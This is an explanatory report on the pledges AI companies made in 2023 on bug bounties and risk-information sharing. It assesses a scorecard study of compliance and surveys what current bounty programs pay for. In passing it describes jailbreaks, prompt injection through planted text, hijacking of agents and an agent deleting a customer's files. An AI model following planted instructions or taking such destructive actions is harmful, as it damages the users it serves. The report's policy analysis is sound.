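# AI Developers' Pledges on Outside Vulnerability Reporting and Risk-Information Sharing

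## What did the companies promise in 2023?

The 2023 White House voluntary commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) that sixteen companies made to US President Joe Biden's administration. In the fourth, the reporting pledge, companies promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their AI systems and report them responsibly. In the second, the sharing pledge, they promised to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments. The other six cover testing models before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, marking AI-generated pictures and sound, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, studying harms to society, and using AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

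The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet dated July 21, lists the first seven companies to sign: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI, which signed a different set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is not among these companies.

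Biden called the promises "real" and "concrete", and Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, spoke of "specific and concrete practices" in the company's announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the wording often vague and pointed out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. They also objected that sixteen very different businesses, some of which largely do not build models, signed essentially the same text.

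### Flaws, bounties and safe harbors

A "flaw" is anything wrong with an AI system that an outsider might want to report, including both security vulnerabilities and unsafe behaviors. A security vulnerability is a defect that lets someone gain access, take data or run actions they are not entitled to, such as a bug in a chatbot's website that lets one customer read another's conversations. An unsafe behavior is something harmful or unintended that the model does, such as giving a user working instructions for making a nerve agent. This can happen without anyone breaking into a computer system, while the servers run as their engineers intended.

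A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for those same instructions written as a scene in a novel. Jailbreaks don't fit clearly into either of the two categories. The user defeats a defense, which resembles hacking, but gets an answer rather than access to anyone's computer.

The distinction between security vulnerabilities and safety issues affects where people send reports. Anthropic takes reports of security vulnerabilities through a form on its website and reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues at a separate email address. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) listed two private bug bounty programs, one for security vulnerabilities and one for model safety issues.

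A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. A company might pay $1,000 for a way into customer accounts but nothing for a jailbreak, because jailbreaks are outside the scope. A disclosure policy is a company's published rules for how to report a flaw and what the reporter can expect, with or without payment. A typical one might give an address, promise a reply within a week and ask the finder to keep the flaw private until it is fixed.

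Researchers also worry that a company might sue them or suspend their accounts, and the 2023 commitments contain neither a legal nor a technical safe harbor. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows stated rules, so that someone can probe a login page without fear of a hacking lawsuit. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of people doing such research. Automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher who types two hundred jailbreak attempts into a chatbot from a criminal doing the same thing.

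### The reporting pledge

The full July text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, gives the reporting pledge a heading and two sentences. The first sentence creates no duty, since in it the companies only acknowledge that AI systems may still have weaknesses and vulnerabilities after "robust red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to see what goes wrong.

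The second sentence contains the duty. For systems within scope, companies can either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Responsible disclosure usually means telling the company privately and allowing time for a fix before going public.

Companies could meet this pledge by either starting a new bounty program or extending an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate tests. Adobe met the pledge as worded by extending its existing bounty program to Firefly, its image generator, but it passed only one of the two tests because it had not started a new program.

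The pledge sets no minimum payment, no deadline for answering a report, and no duty to fix anything. A company could pay for a report, file it away and still comply. The July fact sheet's summary of the same pledge describes a "robust reporting mechanism" that gets problems "found and fixed quickly", but the full text does not mention fixing.

The pledge covers only flaws in AI systems. Flaws that AI finds in other software are the focus of efforts like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which partner organizations use a Claude model to scan their code.

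### Two readings of the same promise

On a generous reading of those two sentences, a company keeps the pledge once a bounty program covers some part of its AI products. On a strict reading, it must also reward people who report unsafe behaviors in the models themselves.

In mid-2024, one year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described Google's bounty program as technically meeting the commitment while excluding jailbreaks and cases where someone gets the model to help with misuse. Google had kept its promise on a generous reading, since its bounty program covered AI, but not on a strict one, since an outsider could expect no reward for showing that a Google model would help with misuse.

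The pledge's wording favors the generous reading. It mentions unsafe behaviors in the option to create new bounties, contests or prizes, but the option to extend an existing program mentions only "AI systems". The whole pledge also appears under the heading "Security", next to the promise to protect model weights.

The pledge's purpose suggests that it covers more than security vulnerabilities. The reporting pledge exists to catch what red-teaming misses, and the first of the eight commitments lists what red-teaming should look for: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias and discrimination. Most of these are model behaviors that can occur without a defect in any website. A bounty program that rejects reports of such behavior catches very little of what the pledge's first sentence warns about. The pledge's title also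 refers to "issues and vulnerabilities", which suggests that the drafters had more than vulnerabilities in mind.

Transformer counted OpenAI's bounty program, which excluded issues with its models, as a broken promise. But it also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the site AI Lab Watch, as saying that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies" because the pledge's language is so vague.

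Even on the generous reading, a bug bounty program that excludes AI entirely does not meet the pledge. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program as evidence that it had kept the pledge, but Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because Salesforce had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

### The sharing pledge

The sharing pledge is longer and less firm. In its heading, companies commit to "work toward" information sharing among companies and governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent (unplanned) capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. For example, a developer that finds a jailbreak and suspects it works on rival models too would warn the rivals before anyone abuses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* described plans for such a process, in which leading developers would tell each other about vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous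 capabilities, along with the remedies.

The only firm duty under the heading is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which the companies can develop and adopt shared standards and best practices. A shared standard might be an agreed method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, which is different from a warning that a particular model has failed the test. Warnings come up only in the next sentence, under which the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities, risks and threats but does not have to. In the last sentence, the companies undertake to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide what is appropriate.

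So a company could plausibly join a standards group, never pass on a warning, and still keep the only firm promise in the pledge. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen companies with joining a forum because all sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information.

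The fact sheet also words this pledge more firmly than the full text it summarizes. The companies "commit to sharing information across the industry" and with governments in the fact sheet, but commit only to work toward doing so in the full text.

Companies have interpreted the sharing pledge generously. Meta claimed to have met it by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for this because they held that sharing has to go beyond what a company tells the public anyway. Their interpretation seems better, since the sixth commitment already covers public reports and the sharing pledge would otherwise add little.

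Even a soft promise has some value. Rivals who exchange information can run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written soon after the July announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might ease that fear and allow closer technical cooperation. They also noted that four of the seven signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) five days after the announcement. The FMF is the industry-supported nonprofit through which large AI developers exchange risk information.

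Incident reporting means notifying an authority after a harmful event, usually within a deadline set by law. For example, a company might have to tell a state agency within days that its model was involved in a cyberattack. The companies did not promise this in 2023. Their pledge to share risk information has no deadline and names no authority, though it does cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

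### Which models, and for how long

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. On the day of the signing, this limit therefore excluded every model the public could use. The words "for systems within scope" apply the same limit to the reporting pledge, although they cover the option of creating new bounties and perhaps not that of extending old ones. The sharing pledge mentions no particular models, so the limit barely affects it.

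The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means as of July 2023, the clause covers every later model stronger than GPT-4, which now includes the flagship models of all the leading signatories. If it means at the time of each release, a company whose newest model ranks second in the world has no obligations under the clause. The list of named models suggests the fixed date, but the wording allows either reading.

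The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". That made sense for the new signatories. The new wording covers, for example, a Cohere model that beats Cohere's previous best but falls short of GPT-4, which the July wording would have excluded. Smaller and cheaper models can fall outside both versions, however many people use them. It is unclear from the September document whether the new clause also replaced the old one for the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by judging each company on its flagship model, while conceding that other models might also be in scope.

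Another change in September required the forum's information sharing to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company that has promised a customer confidentiality can therefore cite the contract as a reason to withhold a warning. The wording of the reporting pledge did not change.

According to the same sentence in both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The administration's September announcement called the commitments "an important bridge to government action." The sentence on duration does not specify whose regulations count, whether one pledge can lapse while the others continue, or who decides what is substantially the same. Some laws that might qualify now exist, including California's SB 53, for which Anthropic keeps a compliance framework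 alongside its voluntary safety policy.

Neither a change of president nor an edit to a company's website ends the commitments under that sentence. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues observe that the companies' promises remained in place. In November 2024, Anthropic still listed the White House commitments among its voluntary commitments. By March 2025 they were no longer on the page, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose findings People of Color in Tech (2025) reported. The 2023 text has no procedure for withdrawing from a pledge, and under it nobody is responsible for objecting when a company stops mentioning one.

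## How do public scorecards rate the two promises?

With no official monitoring, academics and journalists tried to check whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, grading all sixteen signatories on all eight commitments. On average, the companies earned 34.4% of the available points for the reporting pledge and 53.1% for the sharing pledge.

Both averages depend heavily on how the promises were divided into points. Half of the companies kept the reporting pledge as worded. The sharing average falls to 37.5% without the point that every company got for joining the same government consortium.

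### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the White House text. Two indicators cover the reporting pledge and four cover the sharing pledge. Sixteen companies each received a 1 or 0 on all 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

The researchers used only documents that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and bug bounty pages. They excluded leaks, press coverage and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score through what it chose to publish. They collected the main documents by hand, then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They reviewed hundreds of documents in all.

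Two of the four authors independently scored each company on every indicator, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each.

The paper calls this "substantial agreement", but two scorers awarding points at random, each at roughly the final rate of 53%, would agree about 50% of the time. The actual figure of 75.6% is only about halfway between that and perfect agreement. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. The team also worked out the detailed criteria while scoring, as disputes came up. That is a reasonable way to handle a vague text, but a second team using the same text might well get different scores.

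A zero means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. The companies promised to publish what they did only under the sixth commitment, on public reports. Wang and colleagues accept that some may have kept their other promises without telling anyone.

A zero is more informative for the reporting pledge than for the sharing pledge. A bounty has to attract strangers, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it, which is why the authors found the low scores surprising. If researchers searching online can't find a bounty that covers a company's AI, someone who stumbles on a flaw probably can't either. Warnings between developers are usually confidential, and a company may not be free to publish what it has told a government, so a zero for sharing is weak evidence that nothing was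 shared.

The study was published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and as a longer preprint. Both versions give the same 34.4% average for the reporting pledge and the same percentages for the four sharing indicators. Only the preprint includes every company's scores, with a reason for each.

The average across all eight commitments is 53% in the preprint's abstract, 54% in the conference version's abstract and 53.3% in the body of both versions.

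### Scores on the reporting pledge

The table shows the scores Wang and colleagues gave each company on the two reporting indicators, along with the overall sharing score. All the scores are based on evidence published by the end of 2024.

| Company | New bounty, contest or prize | AI included in existing bounty | Reporting pledge | Sharing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
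| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| Amazon | No | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Google | No | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Meta | No | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Adobe | No | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Inflection | Yes | No | 50% | 25% |
| IBM | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Salesforce | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Scale AI | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Stability AI | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Apple | No | No | 0% | 25% |
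| Cohere | No | No | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | No | No | 0% | 25% |
| Palantir | No | No | 0% | 25% |
| **Average** | **25%** | **43.8%** | **34.4%** | **53.1%** |

Three companies received full marks and five received half marks, for a total of 5.5 points out of a possible 16, or 34.4%. Of the eight commitments, only the one on protecting model weights has a lower average.

This average is flawed because the rubric treats the pledge's two alternatives as separate duties. Inflection, for example, had no bug bounty before the pledge, so it started a pilot program and earned the first point, but lost the second because it had no existing program to extend. Amazon, Google and Meta extended programs they already had and, like Adobe, got half marks for doing what the pledge allowed.

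If either option is enough, 8 of the 16 companies complied, or 50%. The eight are Adobe and all seven companies that signed in July 2023. The other eight companies, which all signed later, scored no points. The 34.4% average hides this difference between early and later signatories.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the overall scores, with the July group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. They doubt that time explains the gap, since even the September group had more than 15 months before the cutoff. They guess that the July group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely for bounties. A company with a popular chatbot and a large security team has reasons to pay for bug reports even without a pledge to the White House, so even a full score can't show that the pledge changed its behavior.

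Some of the zeros may also belong to companies with few systems that a bounty could cover. Palantir automatically received full marks on protecting model weights because, to the authors' knowledge, it is not a frontier model developer. They made no such allowance for the reporting pledge, although its option to create new bounties applies only to "systems within scope".

#### Borderline cases

Several of the scores could have gone the other way. Cohere's disclosure policy mentions an invite-only bounty program run with Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programs. Wang and colleagues gave Cohere no point because they had too little information to evaluate the program. Yet they gave Inflection a point for a closed pilot and Anthropic one for an invite-only program. They may have found more detail about those two. If they had given Cohere a point too, nine companies would have counted as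 complying.

Apple had extended its bounty program to Private Cloud Compute, the server system that processes its AI requests, but the scorecard gave Apple no credit because it did not count this as covering AI systems. That is defensible if "AI systems" means models, but the pledge's text doesn't make clear whether the servers count, and a flaw that exposed what users had asked Apple's AI would matter a great deal to them.

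The decision on Scale AI is easier to accept. The company had helped launch Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, with a prize pool. But the pledge mentions prizes only for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, and people won these prizes for something else.

The full marks are open to question too, and a company that scored 100% did not necessarily do twice as much as one that scored 50%. Anthropic earned both of its points from a single 2024 document. Its invite-only program for model safety issues counted as a new bounty, and an initiative on universal jailbreaks (single methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many topics) counted as an extension of an existing one. OpenAI's two points also come from one source.

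OpenAI's score is also hard to reconcile with Transformer's mid-2024 report. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with expanding its bounty to include "model issues", whereas Transformer counted the company's pledge as broken because its bounty excluded issues with its models. A later improvement in the program can't explain the difference, because the document behind OpenAI's points dates from 2023, before Transformer's article. Transformer had looked at what the program excluded, which matters more to an outsider hoping to be paid for a jailbreak than whether the program mentions AI.

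The disagreement matters most if the pledge is read strictly, because neither indicator tests separately for rewards for reports of unsafe behavior. The short reasons in the preprint mention vulnerabilities for Inflection, privacy and security issues for Meta, and attack scenarios specific to generative AI for Google. Only Anthropic's entry clearly describes rewards for reports about model safety. Eight companies therefore pass on the generous reading, but the preprint doesn't contain enough evidence to determine how many would pass on the strict one.

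### Scores on the sharing pledge

Pass rates vary widely across the four indicators for the sharing pledge, and the preprint's reasons for its scores show what companies had to do to earn each point.

| Indicator | Companies with the point | Share | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a forum on safety standards | 16 | 100% | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% | Mostly membership of the FMF or the AI Alliance |
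| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% | Mostly membership of the FMF |
| Shares information with government | 2 | 12.5% | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

Together the companies earned 34 of 64 possible points, an average of 53.1%. The first indicator accounts for 16 of the 34, but it doesn't distinguish the companies because they all passed it in the same way. Without it, they earned 18 of 48 points, or 37.5%, close to the 34.4% for the reporting pledge.

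A score for strict compliance should include the forum indicator, because joining a forum was the pledge's only firm requirement. All sixteen companies met it. The score without that indicator, 37.5%, is better for judging whether companies shared information, because Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that consortium members exchanged sensitive information about risks.

Even that is probably a little too high. Scale AI gets the point for sharing with other companies in the preprint's grid of scores but not in its written explanation, which says the company's partnerships were commercial and did not mainly aim to advance AI safety. The body of the paper lists Scale AI's overall score as 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30, which is its total without the disputed point, so the grid is probably wrong. If so, eight companies passed this indicator, or 50% rather than the 56.3% in both versions.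 The overall average for sharing then falls to 51.6%, or 35.4% without the forum indicator.

#### Membership as evidence

Most of these scores come from membership lists, which is a bigger problem than one stray point. The written criteria for sharing with other companies are demanding. The information must go beyond what is public and concern risks, capabilities or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the main purpose of sharing it must be safety. But for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the preprint's evidence is that each company belongs to the FMF and that the FMF facilitates information sharing. The same membership earns them a second point, for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks.

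As a result, a company that joined the consortium and the FMF scored 75% on the sharing pledge without having to show that it had passed on any warnings. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each scored 75%. Amazon and Meta had joined the FMF only in May 2024, seven months before the cutoff.

Wang and colleagues could hardly have done much better with public documents, since companies don't publish their confidential warnings to each other. Membership of a body set up partly for such exchanges is some evidence that they take place, but members could still share almost nothing.

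The preprint's scoring of memberships was also uneven. IBM and Salesforce each got the point for sharing with companies because they belong to the AI Alliance, an industry group, and the preprint gives no further reason. Inflection belonged to the Partnership on AI but got nothing because its involvement did not appear to include private sharing between companies. Adobe's work with other companies on labeling the origin of images and video failed for much the same reason. If the preprint had required the same evidence for the AI Alliance, IBM and Salesforce might also have been denied the point, leaving only the six FMF members with a pass, or 37.5%.

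This also affects one of the study's main findings, that FMF members do better. Across all 30 indicators, the six members average 74.4% and the other ten companies average 40.7%. Some of that gap comes from the rubric, which gives two points just for joining the FMF. But two points out of 30 is less than 7 percentage points, so most of the 34-point gap must come from elsewhere. The effect is much larger on the sharing pledge. With the forum indicator left out, FMF members have 14 of 18 possible points and the other ten companies have 4 of 30. Membership accounts for 12 of the members' 14 points.

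#### Sharing with governments

The government indicator is the strictest of the four and the hardest to meet by joining a group. A company earned the point only if it had started, on its own initiative, a lasting arrangement to give a government non-public information about risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI qualified, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release.

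The other companies had plenty of contact with governments, but Wang and colleagues did not count it. Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a US Senate forum on AI, but the Senate initiated it and no continuing exchange followed. Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI sold services to the federal government but had not disclosed what they told it about risks. Inflection had answered questions from the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the researchers found no evidence that its answers included anything non-public. Nvidia had worked with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on identifying AI-generated images.

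Most of these decisions seem right, because selling software to a ministry differs from warning it about a danger. The requirement that the exchange be ongoing is more debatable. The pledge commits companies only to "work toward" sharing, and a single candid briefing is arguably a step in that direction. Still, if any meeting with officials had counted as evidence, nearly every company would have passed, and the indicator would have been as uninformative as the one for joining a forum.

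### Where the companies graded themselves

Wang and colleagues list eight companies that had published some account of their own conduct under the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers disagree with two of these accounts on points relevant to the two promises.

Meta claimed in a document prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain that it had met the sharing pledge by publishing material about its models. The material earned credit under the sixth commitment instead, but this did not lower Meta's score on the sharing pledge. Meta still scored 75% through its memberships, the same as Google and Microsoft.

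Salesforce lost points in the dispute over whether its bug bounty program covered AI systems. It presented the program as a way to prevent AI-powered cyber threats, but attackers can use AI to break into ordinary software, so a bounty meant to stop them may pay only for flaws in that software. If the program did cover Salesforce's AI systems, one more sentence on a web page saying so would have raised the company's score from 0% to 50% and the number of complying companies from eight to nine.

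The Salesforce case points to a weakness in the scoring as a whole. Seven of the eight companies that published accounts of their own conduct earned at least one point on the reporting pledge, compared with only one of the other eight, Adobe. Companies that run good programs may be more willing to write about them, but better paperwork will also raise a company's score when the scorecard is built from company documents. The scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

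Company pages also change, so following Wang and colleagues' method today could turn up different evidence. They praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its voluntary commitments beside the steps it had taken, and they recommended that other developers do the same. The Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from that page by March 2025.

The paper recommends writing a duty to publish into the promise. It suggests, for example, that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, and in particular what they changed because of it. Such a report would have settled the Salesforce dispute at once. It would help less with the sharing pledge, because a company could state how many warnings it had sent but would often have to keep their contents private.

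### An earlier survey and two broader indices

The fullest check before this study was Melissa Heikkilä's survey *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, which MIT Technology Review published in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments. Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All except Inflection answered, and outside researchers commented on the replies. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks and on investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and outside reporting of flaws.

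Heikkilä's survey and the later study reached similar verdicts on both pledges, although the survey used answers given to a journalist and the study used published documents. Their agreement mildly supports both findings, and the support would be stronger if companies hadn't supplied nearly all of the evidence. The survey also covered only the first seven signatories, all of which pass the reporting pledge on the later scorecard if either kind of bounty is enough. Its doubts about outside reporting therefore concern the companies that do best on that scorecard.

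Newer scorecards are broader. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their overall safety practices. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported in July that seven experts had graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas.

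That ranking is consistent with Anthropic's high scores in the older study, but it isn't a newer grade for either pledge, because the grades Krishan describes cover broad areas such as transparency, safety frameworks and governance. A company could score well in such an area for its published policies even if its bounty program rejected reports of jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also worked on. The index scores developers each year on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, including the data and computing power used to build them, their capabilities, their risks and their effects on society. It measures openness to the public. A developer could publish a great deal about its models and never warn a rival about a jailbreak, so a high score is poor evidence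 that it has kept the sharing pledge.

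## Which flaws do the bug bounty programs pay for?

Bug bounty programs at the leading AI companies pay mainly for security vulnerabilities. Rewards for unsafe behaviors have lower maximums, cover only a few kinds of harm, and often go only to researchers the company has vetted.

Meta, for example, pays up to $130,000 for a way to take over someone's account, and its assistant, Meta AI, is among the products in scope. For its language models, however, Meta asks for reports of privacy or security issues, such as a way to extract a model's training data. TechRadar reported that in early 2025 Meta paid $10,000 to Sandeep Hodkasia, a researcher who had found that users could read other people's prompts to Meta AI. The defect was in Meta's servers, not in the model. Someone who showed that a Meta model would give instructions for making a poison could expect no reward under the same rules, even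 though the reporting pledge gives unsafe behaviors as its example of what companies should encourage people to report.

### The main programs

The table lists the main programs at five companies that made the pledge, with the latest known top payment for each.

| Program | Start | Who can take part | Top payment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | April 2023 | Public | $172,000 with bonuses | Security vulnerabilities |
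| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Public | $7,500 | Harmful actions by AI agents and some other abuse, but not jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | 2025 (ongoing since July 2026) | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks on biology |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Public since May 2026 | Public | No maximum given in its policy | Security vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | 2024 or earlier | Invited researchers | $25,000 (May 2025) | Unsafe behaviors, mainly universal jailbreaks |
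| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 (AI covered since 2023) | Public | $30,000 with bonuses | Security vulnerabilities and some abuse |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | October 2023 | Public | $30,000 (February 2025) | Security vulnerabilities |
| Meta Bug Bounty | 2011 (AI covered since 2023) | Public | $300,000 across all products | Security and privacy flaws |

Amazon had also added AI to an existing bounty program by the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, but their yes-or-no score doesn't show whether Amazon pays for reports of unsafe behavior.

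Companies' published totals show little about what they pay for flaws in AI. Meta's bounty page lists $2,021,160 for 2026 so far and about $28 million since the program began, but those sums also cover Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the company's headsets. Meta paid for nearly 600 of the nearly 10,000 reports researchers sent in 2024, or about 6%, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026. Google has published a separate total for AI, just over $430,000 by October 2025.

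Confidentiality terms vary too. In its public program, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but asks them to tell nobody else until it gives written permission. OpenAI's biology bounties are much stricter. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company. That makes sense for prompts that might help someone build a weapon, but it also means participants can't tell the public whether they broke the safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for that information.

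### Whose harm counts

In October 2023, Google listed in detail the AI flaws it would and would not pay for (Google, 2023). Several paid categories involve prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file and an AI system treats it as instructions. Google pays if the planted text changes a victim's account without the victim noticing. It also pays for flaws that let someone extract sensitive, non-public training data or steal the exact weights of a confidential model.

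Google does not pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden or false content in their own session, for example by jailbreaking it. It also excludes harmful answers that are already available online. It judges wrong outputs and misclassifications by whether they have a feasible path to "Google or user harm".

That phrase explains much of the pattern across the industry. When a prompt injection empties someone's mailbox, the victim is a customer, and a security team knows how to deal with that. When a model helps a user with a nerve agent, the user has what they wanted and the company's systems are intact. The people in danger are strangers who may never have used the product. Yet the reporting pledge was meant to catch dangers such as this.

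Google kept this boundary when it created a dedicated AI program two years later. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, told researchers to report content-based safety concerns through the feedback buttons in Google's products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", a term for models acting against their makers' intentions. It does pay up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and prompt injection is one way to carry out such an attack, so Google apparently pays for the damage and not for the injection alone.

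Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers a similar range. SecurityWeek listed familiar software flaws, such as code injection and faulty access controls, alongside a few types specific to AI. These include inference manipulation (changing what a model answers without changing the model itself) and inferential information disclosure (getting a model to reveal data it should keep private). Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for either in May 2026, and offers the same in a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Microsoft's December 2024 rules limited the Copilot program to technical vulnerabilities, which appears to exclude jailbreaks, even though they might sound like inference manipulation.

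Anthropic's public program excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people to email reports of these, but doesn't promise in the program's policy to pay for them. Its private program may pay for a serious jailbreak. Under the public program's policy, Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

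OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the public program that goes furthest toward rewarding reports of unsafe behavior. At its launch in March, OpenAI (2026) said the program would accept issues that pose real safety risks but aren't security vulnerabilities. Much of the program concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks that hijack a customer's agent. It also pays for reports of some harmful actions that agents take without any attacker, if the report shows plausible and material harm. For example, a report of an agent deleting a customer's files while tidying a folder might qualify.

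Jailbreaks remain out of scope even there. OpenAI's examples are mild, such as getting the model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. It handles more serious cases through private campaigns on particular harms, or through case-by-case rewards for flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A flaw that lets a model give dangerous help may not meet the remediation condition, because there is often no discrete fix.

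### Why companies don't pay for single jailbreaks

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A programmer can often repair a login page by changing a few lines of code, but no single line causes a model to answer a cleverly worded request that it should refuse. The usual remedies are more training or an extra filter, and either can make the model refuse innocent requests as well.

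Jailbreaks are also hard to reproduce. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that ordinary bounty rules assume software that does the same thing every time, such as a login page that either checks a password correctly or doesn't. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work the next time. If the company has updated the model in the meantime, its staff may never see what the reporter saw. Google prefers its feedback buttons partly because they record the model version and the conversation's context.

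People can reword a successful jailbreak in many ways, so a company that paid for each version could spend a large sum on one weakness. Software bounty programs handle duplicates by paying once for each underlying cause, as Anthropic does in its public program. But with a language model, it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks have the same cause.

These are good reasons for keeping single jailbreaks out of a program designed for software bugs, but weaker reasons for paying nothing at all. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a vulnerability reward program isn't "the right format" for content-related issues. Google may well be right that feedback buttons give its engineers better data, but it could still pay for the most useful reports submitted that way, which now take the same work and earn the reporter nothing.

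Companies can also pay for flaws that appear only intermittently. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time. But an attack that works one time in ten earns nothing under this rule, even though a criminal who used it on a million agents could expect to hijack about 100,000 of them.

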